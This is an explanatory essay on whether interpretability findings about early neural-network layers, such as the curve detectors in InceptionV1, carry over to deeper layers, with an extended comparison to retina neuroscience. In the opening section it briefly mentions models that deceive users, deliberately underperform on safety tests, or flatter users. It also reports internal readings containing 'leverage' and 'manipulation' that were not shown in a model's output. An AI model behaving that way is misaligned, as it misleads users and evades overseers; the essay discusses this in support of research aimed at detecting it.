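# Do interpretability results on simple early layers generalize to harder parts of a network?

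## Early layers, circuits and four meanings of "generalize"

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how the parts inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Training creates those parts by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, so the finished network comes without a description of how it works. Many of the most detailed explanations so far concern the layers closest to the input, where a network that recognizes images picks out edges, colour contrasts and simple shapes. It is still unclear whether such results carry over to the rest of the network.

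The behaviour that worries people about advanced AI systems is very different from edge detection. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by about thirty researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hope that interpretability methods will help detect models that deceive their users, deliberately underperform in safety tests, or give dishonest answers to suit a user's beliefs. Such planning and deceit presumably depend on processing many steps removed from the raw input. If researchers can learn little about those steps from results on early layers, careful work on those layers offers less reassurance than its quality suggests.

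### Layers, units and weights

A neural network carries out a long calculation in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer before it and puts out a new list, and every entry in the new list is the output of one unit, or artificial neuron. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias, b), and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In a common case the whole calculation is

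y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Taking the maximum with zero is a form of rectification, in which the unit passes on signals above a threshold and discards the rest. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and depth would add nothing. An early layer is few processing steps from the input and a deep layer is many, but an early layer isn't necessarily simple.

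For example, a unit can detect vertical edges in a three by three patch of pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, if its weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, with no bias. A patch that is black on the left and white on the right gives 3. A uniform patch gives 0, and the mirror-image edge gives −3, which rectification turns into 0. A second unit detects horizontal edges, black above and white below. A unit in the next layer adds the vertical detector's output just below some point to the horizontal detector's output just to the right of it, with a bias of −4. One edge alone contributes at most 3, so the unit outputs 0 after rectification, while both together give 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, so the unit responds to the upper left corner of a white square.

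A convolutional network, long the standard design for image recognition, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so one edge detector covers the whole picture. In these networks, "unit" refers to all the copies of a detector together, which engineers call a channel. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that influences it, along with the sign and strength of that influence. Receptive fields usually widen with depth.

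Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. The layers between them, called MLP layers, process each token separately. The stream has few dimensions compared with the number of units that use it. One MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the MLP units in the earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

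The residual stream also makes depth harder to measure. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer removes it, so a late layer can directly read an early layer's output or the original token. Elhage and colleagues describe a path that runs from the input token to the output without passing through any layer and helps the model learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A unit's position in a transformer therefore sets an upper limit on the number of computational steps behind it, but the unit may use far fewer.

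A layer's position does matter on average. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) tested ResNet-50, an image network with sixteen main blocks. After each block, they trained a separate classifier to name the object in the picture using only weighted sums of that block's output. A classifier given the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error rate fell to 77% after eight blocks and 31% after the last, so about two thirds of the improvement came in the second half of the network. No layer can add information about the picture, so the improvement came from putting information already in the pixels into a form that a simple classifier could use.

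*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, offers related evidence for language models. Its main method estimates which words an internal state disposes the model to produce, now or later in the text. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readings were noisy and mostly uninterpretable. In later layers, they included intermediate steps of reasoning and, in safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "manipulation", even where the model's output did not make such deliberation explicit. This fits the view that the worrying behaviour depends on deeper processing, but the method detects only content in a form close to single words, so it could miss complex processing in the first third.

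### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input represented by a unit or by a direction in a layer's activity. A direction is a weighted combination of units. A circuit is a set of units or features and the connections they use to carry out a computation. The two edge detectors and the corner detector form a circuit of three units. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used these terms to describe the image network InceptionV1, where they traced curve detectors near the input and, deeper in the network, a four-layer circuit that recognizes dog heads.

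Many units are hard to analyze this way because they respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. They explain that if a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which makes the weight hard to interpret.

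The leading explanation for this mixing is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another but vastly more that are nearly so, and the small overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at once. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in small test networks by making each feature active less often. A network can also mix features that it has already separated. Olah and colleagues found a clean car detector in one layer of InceptionV1, but the next layer spread the car feature across units that mainly detect dogs.

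Four tools recur in this literature:

- Reading weights means working out what a unit computes from the numbers on its incoming connections, as with the edge detector above.
- Top-activating examples are the inputs, out of a large collection, that drive a unit hardest, and a researcher looks for what they have in common.
- Ablation deletes a unit's signal, usually by setting it to zero, and measures what changes in the output.
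- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of many, in the hope of undoing superposition.

### Early, simple and easy to study

Discussions of early layers tend to conflate being early, being simple and being easy to study. "Early" describes a layer's position in the network. A computation is simple if a short description predicts the unit's output on any input, as nine weights do for the edge detector. How easy something is to study depends partly on which tools researchers have, how much of the system those tools cover, and whether people already have words for what they find.

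A system can be easy to study without being simple. E.J. Chichilnisky, who studies the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020) that the retina is usually better understood than the brain "for technical reasons". Those reasons concern how accessible the retina is, and a very complicated tissue could be just as accessible. Artificial networks are even more accessible, since interpretability researchers have all the weights, as the rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* points out.

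Complete access does not always help, as the first layers of language models show. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, for units that track particular features of text. These features included compound terms such as "social security", which mean something different from their two words taken separately. Detecting two adjacent words is among the simplest language tasks, and the models do it in early layers. Yet every unit examined responded to many unrelated word sequences, and "social security" stood out clearly only when the researchers added up the activity of three units.

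The usual shortcut of looking only at a unit's top-activating examples would have been misleading here. For one early unit in the smallest model, 16 of the 20 top-activating examples from a large body of text were German words beginning with "Schönhe", but the unit also responds to "prime factors". A researcher who looked only at the top examples would have taken it for a detector of German words about beauty.

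Some middle-layer units were easier to interpret than early units that did simpler things. One responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go, and others responded to French text. In the smallest model, ablating a single French unit raised the prediction error on French by an average of 8% and barely changed it on other kinds of text.

The result has limits. Removing one such unit from the largest model worsened its performance by only 0.2%, which suggests that the model no longer depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that it is hard to rule out other, rare meanings for a unit. And they studied single units in 2023, before researchers widely applied sparse autoencoders to language models. The example refutes the rule that early layers are always easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that they are always harder.

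### Four things "generalize" can mean

The claim that early results generalize can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

Transfer of method is the claim that tools which work on early layers also work on deep ones. Reading weights works on the edge detector, and it works on the corner detector for someone who already knows what the two incoming units detect. For the method to transfer to a unit twenty layers further on, the tools must still yield a description, and that description must predict both the unit's response to new pictures and the effect of ablating it. These tests are essential because plausible descriptions are easy to produce. Sharkey and colleagues note that top-activating examples often suggest a sensible meaning even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

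Transfer of pattern is the claim that wiring arrangements found in early layers recur in deep ones. For example, an early unit might add the output of an edge detector to that of its mirror image, and so respond to a vertical edge whichever side is dark. Olah and colleagues describe a similar arrangement deeper in InceptionV1, where separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right converge on units that respond to both. One such case is not enough to establish the claim, because almost any network built from sums and thresholds will contain some unit that combines two alternatives. The claim succeeds if arrangements known from early layers appear often enough in deep ones to make those layers quicker to analyze, and fails if deep circuits mostly use arrangements with no early counterpart. Whether the arrangements recur in the same layers of different networks is a separate question,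 and Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence on it.

Composition is the claim that explanations of early parts can be combined to explain later parts. "This unit detects vertical edges" and "this unit fires when both edge detectors fire" are both fair descriptions, and together they predict that the second unit responds to corners. But at half contrast, each edge detector still gives a clear response of 1.5, while the corner detector receives 3 − 4 = −1 and does not fire. It responds only when the contrast exceeds two thirds. Both descriptions omit signal strength, which caused no problem until they were combined. Composition succeeds if a researcher can replace the units with their descriptions, run the chain, and get roughly the same output as the real network. It fails if small omissions add up along the chain until the prediction is useless, even though each description passed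 its own test.

The remaining claim, forecast of difficulty, is that the effort it took to explain early layers predicts the effort it will take to explain deep ones. If the edge detector took a day to explain and the corner detector took two, a forecaster might extrapolate to a unit in layer twenty. The forecast succeeds if the actual time is close to the estimate. It fails if the unit takes much longer than predicted, and also if it takes much less time, such as an hour.

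A fair test has to fix its list of deep units in advance, because researchers tend to choose ones they can solve. Sharkey and colleagues call this "Streetlight Interpretability" and argue that the tasks studied so far, which were selected for being simple to define and study, give a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. A forecast can also fail even though the method transfers, if the same tools still work but each unit takes a thousand times as long.

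### The retina

The retina is the first stage of vision in the brain, and neuroscientists long treated it as a simple image filter before they discovered how much more it computes. Its function is still easier to state than that of most brain regions. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019) describes it as the source of all visual input to the brain, which turns light into neural signals and does some initial processing on them. The retina has five main classes of neuron, whose cell bodies lie in three layers. Photoreceptors, in the outermost layer, convert light into electrical signals. Bipolar cells, in the middle layer, carry those signals inward. The middle layer also holds horizontal cells and most of the amacrine cells, which connect sideways and let one part of the image influence the response to another. Ganglion cells, in the innermost layer, are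 the output neurons, and their long fibres form the optic nerve. In a human eye, roughly a hundred million photoreceptors feed only about a million of these fibres, so the optic nerve is a bottleneck, a stage with far fewer channels than the stages around it.

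## The case for starting with the early layers

The most detailed case for working upward from the input comes from the Circuits project, a series of articles that a team mainly at OpenAI published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. The team studied InceptionV1, a 2014 convolutional network that classifies photographs from ImageNet. The network has around 10,000 units, few enough for a group to consider studying them one by one. The team began with the 1,056 units in the first five layers.

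Researchers started with the early layers partly for convenience, since early circuits are only a few layers deep and the early layers have relatively few units. There is also a logical reason to start at the input. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divides the reverse engineering of a network into two steps, understanding the units and then understanding the weights that connect them, and points out that the weights make sense only once the units are understood. This is a serious obstacle deep in a network, where a weight connects two units that are not yet understood. In the first layer, every weight applies to a pixel, whose meaning is already known. A researcher can therefore explain the first layer directly, use it to explain the second, and so on.

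### The argument in four premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Units, or combinations of units, stand for properties of the image that people can understand.
2. Someone who understands the units at both ends of a connection can read its weight as a step in an algorithm.
3. The same features and circuits form in different networks.
4. Networks build later features out of earlier ones.

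Readable units and weights let a researcher explain one layer in terms of the layer before it. If networks build later features out of earlier ones, researchers should eventually be able to explain the deep layers by repeating that step. And if the same features form in different networks, they don't have to start again with each new model.

Olah and colleagues deliberately presented the first three premises as speculative, modelling them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They thought their programme could continue even if similar features and circuits did not recur across networks, although researchers would then have to concentrate on a handful of important models. They had examples for the fourth premise, such as a circle detector assembled from curves and a car detector that responds to windows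 above wheels.

High-low frequency detectors are the best answer to the objection that researchers find understandable units because they look for what they expect, since nobody on the team that found these units expected them. They respond to a fine, dense pattern on one side of their receptive field and a coarse, smooth one on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts them with curve detectors, which are natural for a vision system to have and which biologists had already found in the visual cortex of animals. The high-low units confused the team at first, but their use later became clear. A sharp object in front of a blurred background produces this kind of boundary, and boundary detectors in the next layer draw on the high-low units.

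Olah and colleagues wrote that discovering a feature in an artificial network before biologists found it in a brain would be extremely strong evidence for recurrence, and they mentioned high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Researchers have since found something similar. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* describes neurons that respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, whereas the classic cells of the visual cortex respond to differences in brightness. The match is loose, because the units in InceptionV1 just compare fine patterns with coarse ones, while one part of such a neuron's receptive field responds to texture and the other only to precisely arranged patterns, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026).

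The evidence that the same early features recur across artificial networks is stronger than it was in 2020. Olah and colleagues had by then seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and some of the same low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places. They left open whether such cases were typical. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the finding to a vision transformer, using sparse autoencoders to identify curve detectors in its second layer. Each detector is tuned to a particular angle, and together they cover all angles. The architecture still affected other features. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches, and a detector for L-shaped corners in the earliest layer failed whenever the corner fell across more than one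 patch.

### From edge filters to curve detectors

Curve detectors are the Circuits team's most thoroughly studied example, and they show how the premises work together. InceptionV1 builds them in five layers.

The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of weights with alternating positive and negative stripes, so it responds to an edge or stripe at one orientation. Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite signs. One filter detects an edge only at certain positions, and its negative detects edges at the positions it misses.

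Each unit in the second layer has a single weight for each first-layer unit. Some second-layer units add up several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including filters of opposite sign, so they respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark and largely regardless of its exact position. Neuroscientists call similar neurons complex cells.

Each third-layer unit covers a three by three grid of positions in the layer below and can combine edges from different positions. About a quarter of these units detect lines. Others detect corners or tiny curves by combining short edge segments. Each tiny curve detector also responds weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, a flaw the team called an echo. The fourth layer contains larger curve detectors, still with echoes. The fifth layer has ten curve detectors without echoes, each at a different orientation, which respond most strongly to curves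 with a radius of around 60 pixels.

The weights between the fourth and fifth layers explain much of this. A fifth-layer curve detector looks at a five by five grid of positions in the fourth layer, and its output is

y = max(0, b + Σ w_c(i, j) · a_c(i, j)),

where a_c(i, j) is the output of fourth-layer unit c at grid position (i, j), w_c(i, j) is the weight on it, b is the bias, and the sum runs over all units and all 25 positions. For any single fourth-layer unit, the 25 weights form a small picture. When that unit detects curves of the same orientation, the picture is an arc of positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The fifth-layer unit is looking for what Olah and colleagues call "tangent curves", small curves that line up at each point along a larger one. When the fourth-layer unit detects curves of the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative.

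Those negative weights probably explain the missing echoes. An upside-down curve weakly excites the fourth-layer detectors of the preferred orientation, which is their echo, but it strongly excites the detectors of the opposite orientation, which lower the fifth-layer unit's total.

If two curve detectors prefer curves 45 degrees apart, their weights are nearly the same except for a 45-degree rotation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes such rotated copies as a general pattern in InceptionV1. Researchers who have explained one curve detector can apply the same explanation, rotated, to the other nine, which saves a great deal of work.

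The network passes the fourth layer through a bottleneck before it applies the five by five filter, and the 25 weights come from multiplying these two steps together. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut ignores a rectification between the steps.

### How the team tested the explanation

An explanation based on the weights could still be wrong, so the team tested it in several ways. In one test, a program started from an arbitrary image and adjusted the pixels to make a unit respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the program also had to produce images that differed from one another. Because the program added everything in the image to excite the unit, this shows that curves cause the response, though it doesn't rule out other, weaker triggers.

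The team used photographs to study weaker triggers, concentrating on one of the ten units. That unit responds in about 11% of cases, and strong responses are very rare. One team member sorted more than 800 image patches into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to them. Almost all of the strongest responses came from curves. Weak responses, which are far more common, came from a more mixed set of images. The team therefore weighted each level of response by its size and frequency to calculate how much of the unit's average output each group of images accounted for. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55%.

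The team attributed the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. They have some evidence for this, since highlighting the parts of an image that had activated the unit often revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. But they did this check after the labelling, and it uses the unit's response to help decide what counts as a curve. The 55% is best taken as a lower estimate of how well "curve detector" describes the unit's everyday output, and the true figure is unknown.

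Two further tests measured tuning to orientation. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one detector, its response faded and the detector for the next orientation took over. They also drew artificial curves to control orientation and radius exactly. Some of these drawings raised a detector's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. They also responded partly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations, and their responses to a sharp angle grew as the researchers rounded it into a curve.

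The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or radius could move the response by several standard deviations. The description "detects curves of this orientation" therefore fits the average response over similar images well but predicts the response to any single image less accurately.

In the most demanding test, described in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, using only their understanding of how edges become lines and lines become curves. The network has around 50,000 weights, and its curve detectors approximate those in InceptionV1 across a range of radii and orientations. Someone can name a unit correctly after looking at a few pictures, but few people could write working weights for it without understanding the algorithm. The team had explained how InceptionV1 detects the shape of a curve,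 but their copy was less robust to changes in colour and texture, and so lacked some of what makes the original detectors reliable on real photographs.

### What the team conceded

Even the first layer of InceptionV1 was messier than the argument would suggest. In most image networks, the first layer is mainly clean Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, but many of InceptionV1's are messy. The team guessed that the training signal had reached the early layers poorly, because InceptionV1 is older than several techniques that now make deep networks easier to train, but they could not check this. If the guess is right, the way InceptionV1 was trained made its first layer harder to interpret than it needed to be.

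The survey of the first five layers was also uneven. A few families, such as the curve detectors, received months of work, while many units received a few minutes. The team sorted units into families by judgment and described the families as ad hoc, with some probably real and others only convenient. The fifth layer was particularly hard to classify because many of its units have no simple description in terms of lines and textures but aren't yet specific to any object. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting a part of an animal's body, but they still respond to many other things.

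Units that respond to several unrelated features were a bigger problem that the team could describe but not solve. They occur even among the curve detectors. The ten units leave two wide gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations, and the team noted that "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two very different angles, help fill these gaps.

The 1,056 units are only about a tenth of the network. The deeper circuits in the articles, including the one for dog heads, were chosen as examples, not as part of a survey.

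### What later tools found in the same layers

Sparse autoencoders let researchers revisit the mixed units. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the same five layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. For the fifth layer, Gorton followed the Circuits team's method of drawing artificial curves and measuring the response at each orientation. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations where the unit-by-unit survey had found a gap.

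These extra curve detectors were already in the layer, but no single unit represented them. One of the double curve units was a mixture of two ordinary curve features and a third feature that still responded to both angles. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The double feature shrank and the two single ones grew. This supports the suspicion but also shows that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

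The method also helped in the second layer. Gorton's autoencoder took a unit there that the Circuits team couldn't place in any family and split it into features for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrast and edges. In the fifth layer, it split a unit that responded to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count. From the fourth layer on, InceptionV1 divides each layer into parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton trained autoencoders on only one branch in each of the fourth and fifth layers, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. A later experiment on the whole fifth layer showed that many features spread over several branches. Even the most concentrated features, which included curve detectors, had only about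 80% of their weight in one branch. The single-branch autoencoders must therefore have missed some features, as the survey of single units had.

The description changed again in 2026, when Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argued in *Structuring Sparsity* that curve detectors should not be listed separately. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the layer's activity traces a closed loop. Each unit, and each feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, captures one stretch of that loop. Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder whose basic element is a block of several directions. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop.

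The shape of the loop explains some of the older observations. At orientation θ, the block's contribution is a sum of waves,

m(θ) = Σ (p_k cos kθ + q_k sin kθ), for k = 1, 2, 3, …,

where p_k and q_k are fixed directions in the layer's activity. The first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% together. A unit that responds to one direction receives some mixture of these waves. With only the first, its response would follow cos θ and fall to half its peak 60 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Adding an equal amount of the second gives cos θ + cos 2θ, which falls to half at about 39 degrees, so the higher waves make narrower detectors possible. The second wave on its own peaks twice, at 0 and at 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve units cannot tell a curve from the same curve turned half way round.

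A sum of enough waves can fit any closed loop, so the result depends on how much of the variation falls into the first three waves. Fel and colleagues report that this concentration is far from what a random baseline gives. They also conclude that the many curve features of ordinary autoencoders are an artifact of the tool, not a property of the network. That seems right for the autoencoder's features, but the ten original units are parts of the network with their own weights, and interpreting those weights as tangent curves still holds.

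This history affects what it means to call a layer understood. The main claims that the Circuits team tested about its ten units have survived, including what they respond to and how earlier units drive them, but the list of curve detectors has changed. Researchers first listed ten curve detectors and some odd double ones, then a larger family without the gaps, and then one continuous loop. Gorton describes curve detectors as probably the best characterised units in InceptionV1, so the lists of other families in these layers are unlikely to be more complete.

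So a list of correct explanations isn't enough to show that a layer is understood. We also need to measure how much the list leaves out, for example by checking how much of the layer's activity the listed features reconstruct, or how well the network performs when everything else in the layer is removed. The 55% figure is such a measure, but it covers only one unit.

### How far the results generalize

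There is good evidence that the methods transfer within the first five layers, and some evidence that they transfer beyond them. None of the tests on curve detectors is specific to curves, and Olah and colleagues applied several of them to the dog-head unit. Some became laborious, because an artificial dog head requires a three-dimensional model, whereas a curve can be drawn with one line. Olah and colleagues expected reading weights to stay easy, but that holds only where each unit has a single meaning.

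The newer tools also run on later layers. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports colour features concentrated in one branch of a later layer and animal-part features spread more evenly. Fel and colleagues applied their blocks to the final layer of the image transformer DINOv3, where they found features for lighting and shadow. These results show that the tools produce recognizable features in later layers, but they don't yet include anything like the hand-built replacement.

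Some evidence suggests that patterns found in early layers recur in deeper ones. In the dog-head circuit, the final merging step matches the second-layer units that respond to an edge whichever side is dark, and the mirrored pathways resemble the rotated copies among the early curve detectors. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, describes the original Circuits articles as full of such larger-scale findings and treats detailed low-level work as a foundation for more of them. But the researchers chose which deep circuits to describe, and they have not counted how often the early arrangements appear in others.

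The hand-built curve detectors are the strongest evidence for composition in the Circuits articles. Chaining together descriptions of edges, lines and small curves produced a working detector for large curves. But the chain was short, ending in the fifth layer, and it lost robustness to colour and texture. These results don't show whether a chain several times longer would still work.

The team first estimated that the curve family would take a week to understand, but it took months. The researchers had grasped the units' main function at first glance, and they found that this was usually possible for families at a variety of depths, so an estimate of how hard it is to name what a unit detects might hold up. But their estimate was far too low for understanding the units well enough to rebuild them, even though there were only ten, closely related and just five layers from the pixels. There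 is therefore little reason to trust a similar estimate for a unit near the output.

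## Why the retina was taken for a simple filter

Neuroscientists had good reason to treat the retina as a filter. In the usual account, it adjusts its sensitivity to the light level, sharpens the image and sends a compact version down the optic nerve, and the cortex does the difficult processing. Careful experiments supported this account, and most of their findings still hold. But many of the stimuli used could not have revealed a more complicated computation, so the results were weaker evidence about the retina as a whole than they seemed.

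### From the horseshoe crab to the cat

In the 1930s, the American physiologist Keffer Hartline recorded from the eye of the horseshoe crab, where each optic nerve fibre comes almost directly from a receptor. Kuffler (1953) summarized the results in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*. When light falls on a single receptor, its fibre fires for as long as the light stays on, at a rate that depends on the light's strength. When light falls on several receptors, they also inhibit one another, which is called lateral inhibition.

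Lateral inhibition both sharpens and compresses an image. Suppose a row of receptors gets brightness values of 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and each one's output is its own value minus half of each neighbour's. In the middle of the dark stretch, the output is 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, and in the middle of the bright stretch it is 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. At the border, it is 10 − 5 − 10 = −5 on the dark side and 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 on the bright side. Only the edge produces a signal, so the eye sends almost nothing for large uniform areas.

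Hartline then turned to the frog. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled that dissecting a vertebrate's optic nerve had seemed hopeless, but that the frog's fibres lie in a thin layer over the surface of the retina, where he could easily pick up small bundles and split them until one active fibre remained. He called the findings "unexpected". Some fibres fired while a spot of light was on, some fired when it went off, and others fired briefly when it came on and again when it went off. Light could make a given cell fire only within a certain region of the retina, which Hartline called the cell's receptive field.

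Kuffler explored receptive fields in the cat retina with spots of light as small as a tenth of a millimetre across. In a typical cell, light in the middle of the field caused firing, while light in the surrounding ring caused firing only when it was turned off. Other cells had the opposite arrangement. The two regions opposed each other, much as neighbouring receptors do in the crab. In their study of monkey vision, Wiesel and Hubel (1966) described Kuffler's work as extending Hartline's lateral inhibition to mammals.

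Many of the fields Kuffler reported were less regular than the later diagram of two concentric circles, and some had isolated patches far from the centre. A brighter background shrank the field and could eliminate the surround's response. Kuffler had also predicted in 1952 that better methods would uncover "a variety of ganglion cells of different behavior". *Functional Characteristics and Diversity of Cat Retinal Ganglion Cells* (Enroth-Cugell and Robson, 1984) quotes this prediction and adds that researchers at first refined the description of Kuffler's cells instead of looking for other kinds. Enroth-Cugell and Robson had started their own project that way.

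The same lecture gives an engineering reason for the filter. The optic nerve is a bottleneck, so the visual signal should be least redundant there. A balanced centre and surround reduce redundancy. When the whole screen in front of a cat dims, their effects nearly cancel, and the cell's firing changes only slightly and briefly.

### The difference of Gaussians

Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson had by then put numbers on Kuffler's picture. For Enroth-Cugell and Robson (1966), in *The Contrast Sensitivity of Retinal Ganglion Cells of the Cat*, the stimulus was a grating, a pattern of blurred stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. They described a cell's sensitivity to light at each point of its receptive field as

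W(r) = k_c exp[−(r/r_c)²] − k_s exp[−(r/r_s)²].

Here r is the distance from the middle of the field in degrees of visual angle, k_c and k_s are the peak sensitivities of the centre and the surround, and r_c and r_s are the distances at which each falls to 37% of its peak. Each term is a Gaussian, so the model subtracts a broad, shallow bell curve from a narrow, tall one. It predicts the effect of an image by multiplying the brightness at each point by W there and adding up the results. The signs are reversed for a cell that is inhibited by light in the centre.

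One of their cells, number 68, had an r_c of 0.29 degrees and an r_s of 1.6 degrees. Its surround was about 3% as sensitive as its centre at the peak but covered roughly thirty times the area, so its total weight was 90% of the centre's. Under uniform light, the surround would therefore cancel all but a tenth of the centre's signal.

The model also predicts the response to stripes. For a grating with v cycles per degree, the sensitivity is proportional to

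k_c r_c² exp[−(π r_c v)²] − k_s r_s² exp[−(π r_s v)²].

If the centre's total weight counts as 1, cell 68 should have a sensitivity of 0.10 to uniform light, 0.81 to stripes at half a cycle per degree and 0.04 to stripes at two cycles per degree. Sensitivity is low for very wide stripes because they cover both the centre and the surround, whose responses cancel, and for very narrow stripes because the light and dark cancel within the centre. The cell's measured sensitivity did peak at about half a cycle per degree. Human vision is also less sensitive to very coarse and very fine gratings, although its peak is at finer stripes than a cat's.

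The model also predicted cell 68's response to a pattern that Enroth-Cugell and Robson had not used to fit it. They used the grating measurements to calculate how sensitive the cell would be to a single border between light and dark at various positions, and the measured sensitivities agreed well with the calculation.

They were frank about its limits. They chose the curves by eye and fitted them to 21 cells, out of 128 fibres recorded in thirteen cats. Their only justification for using Gaussians was that the mathematics was simple and the fit satisfactory. Even in these cells, the response grew roughly with the square root of contrast rather than in proportion to it.

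### The linear-nonlinear model and white noise

The linear-nonlinear model deals with that last problem by adding a curve after the weighted sum. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, writes it as

R(s) = N(w · s).

The stimulus s lists the contrast (the deviation from average brightness) at each place on the screen and at each recent moment. The list w holds one fixed weight for each entry in s, and w · s = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … is the weighted sum. N is a fixed curve that turns this sum into a firing rate R(s), the average number of spikes, or nerve impulses, that the stimulus should produce. The spatial part of w is the receptive field, so the difference of Gaussians is one possible choice for it. N can include a threshold below which the cell stays silent and a maximum firing rate.

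If N is a simple threshold, this is the same formula as for a single unit in an artificial network. So in this model, a ganglion cell computes no more than one first-layer unit, even though two other stages of neurons come before it.

The list s can be long. For a screen of 256 pixels with three colours and fifteen moments, it has 11,520 entries, and measuring each weight separately with its own spot of light would take far too long. White noise offers a shortcut. The experimenter shows a flickering checkerboard in which every square takes a new random value at every moment, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero contrast. The experimenter then averages the stimuli that came just before spikes. If f_t is the number of spikes at time t and s_t is the stimulus before it, this spike-triggered average is

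a = Σ s_t f_t / Σ f_t.

For a cell that follows the model, the average points in the direction of w. Each possible stimulus can be drawn as an arrow with a mirror image on the other side of w, and the noise produces both equally often. Both give the same weighted sum, so they cause the same number of spikes on average. In the average, the parts of each pair perpendicular to w therefore cancel, leaving only a part along w.

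Once w is known, the curve N is easy to find. The experimenter computes w · s for every moment of the recording, groups moments with similar values, and averages the spike counts in each group. A recording of random flicker therefore yields a complete model of the cell, and the method works on many cells at once.

### A cell that the average misses

The proof shows that a is proportional to w, but the constant of proportionality can be zero. Suppose a cell's response is the square of the stimulus, so it fires equally to brightening and dimming. For simplicity, let the stimulus be a single number that takes five values equally often.

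| Stimulus s | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes, s² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| s × spikes | −8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The cell fires ten spikes, but the bottom row adds up to zero, so the spike-triggered average is zero as well. The same happens with any noise that is symmetric about zero. A long recording gives

a = (1/f̄) Σ s P(s) R(s),

where P(s) is the probability of stimulus s and f̄ is the average number of spikes. If R(s) = s², each term is s³P(s), and the term for s cancels the term for −s. The cell responds vigorously to light, yet the method finds no receptive field.

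Some real cells come close to this, such as the frog fibres that fired both when a light came on and when it went off.

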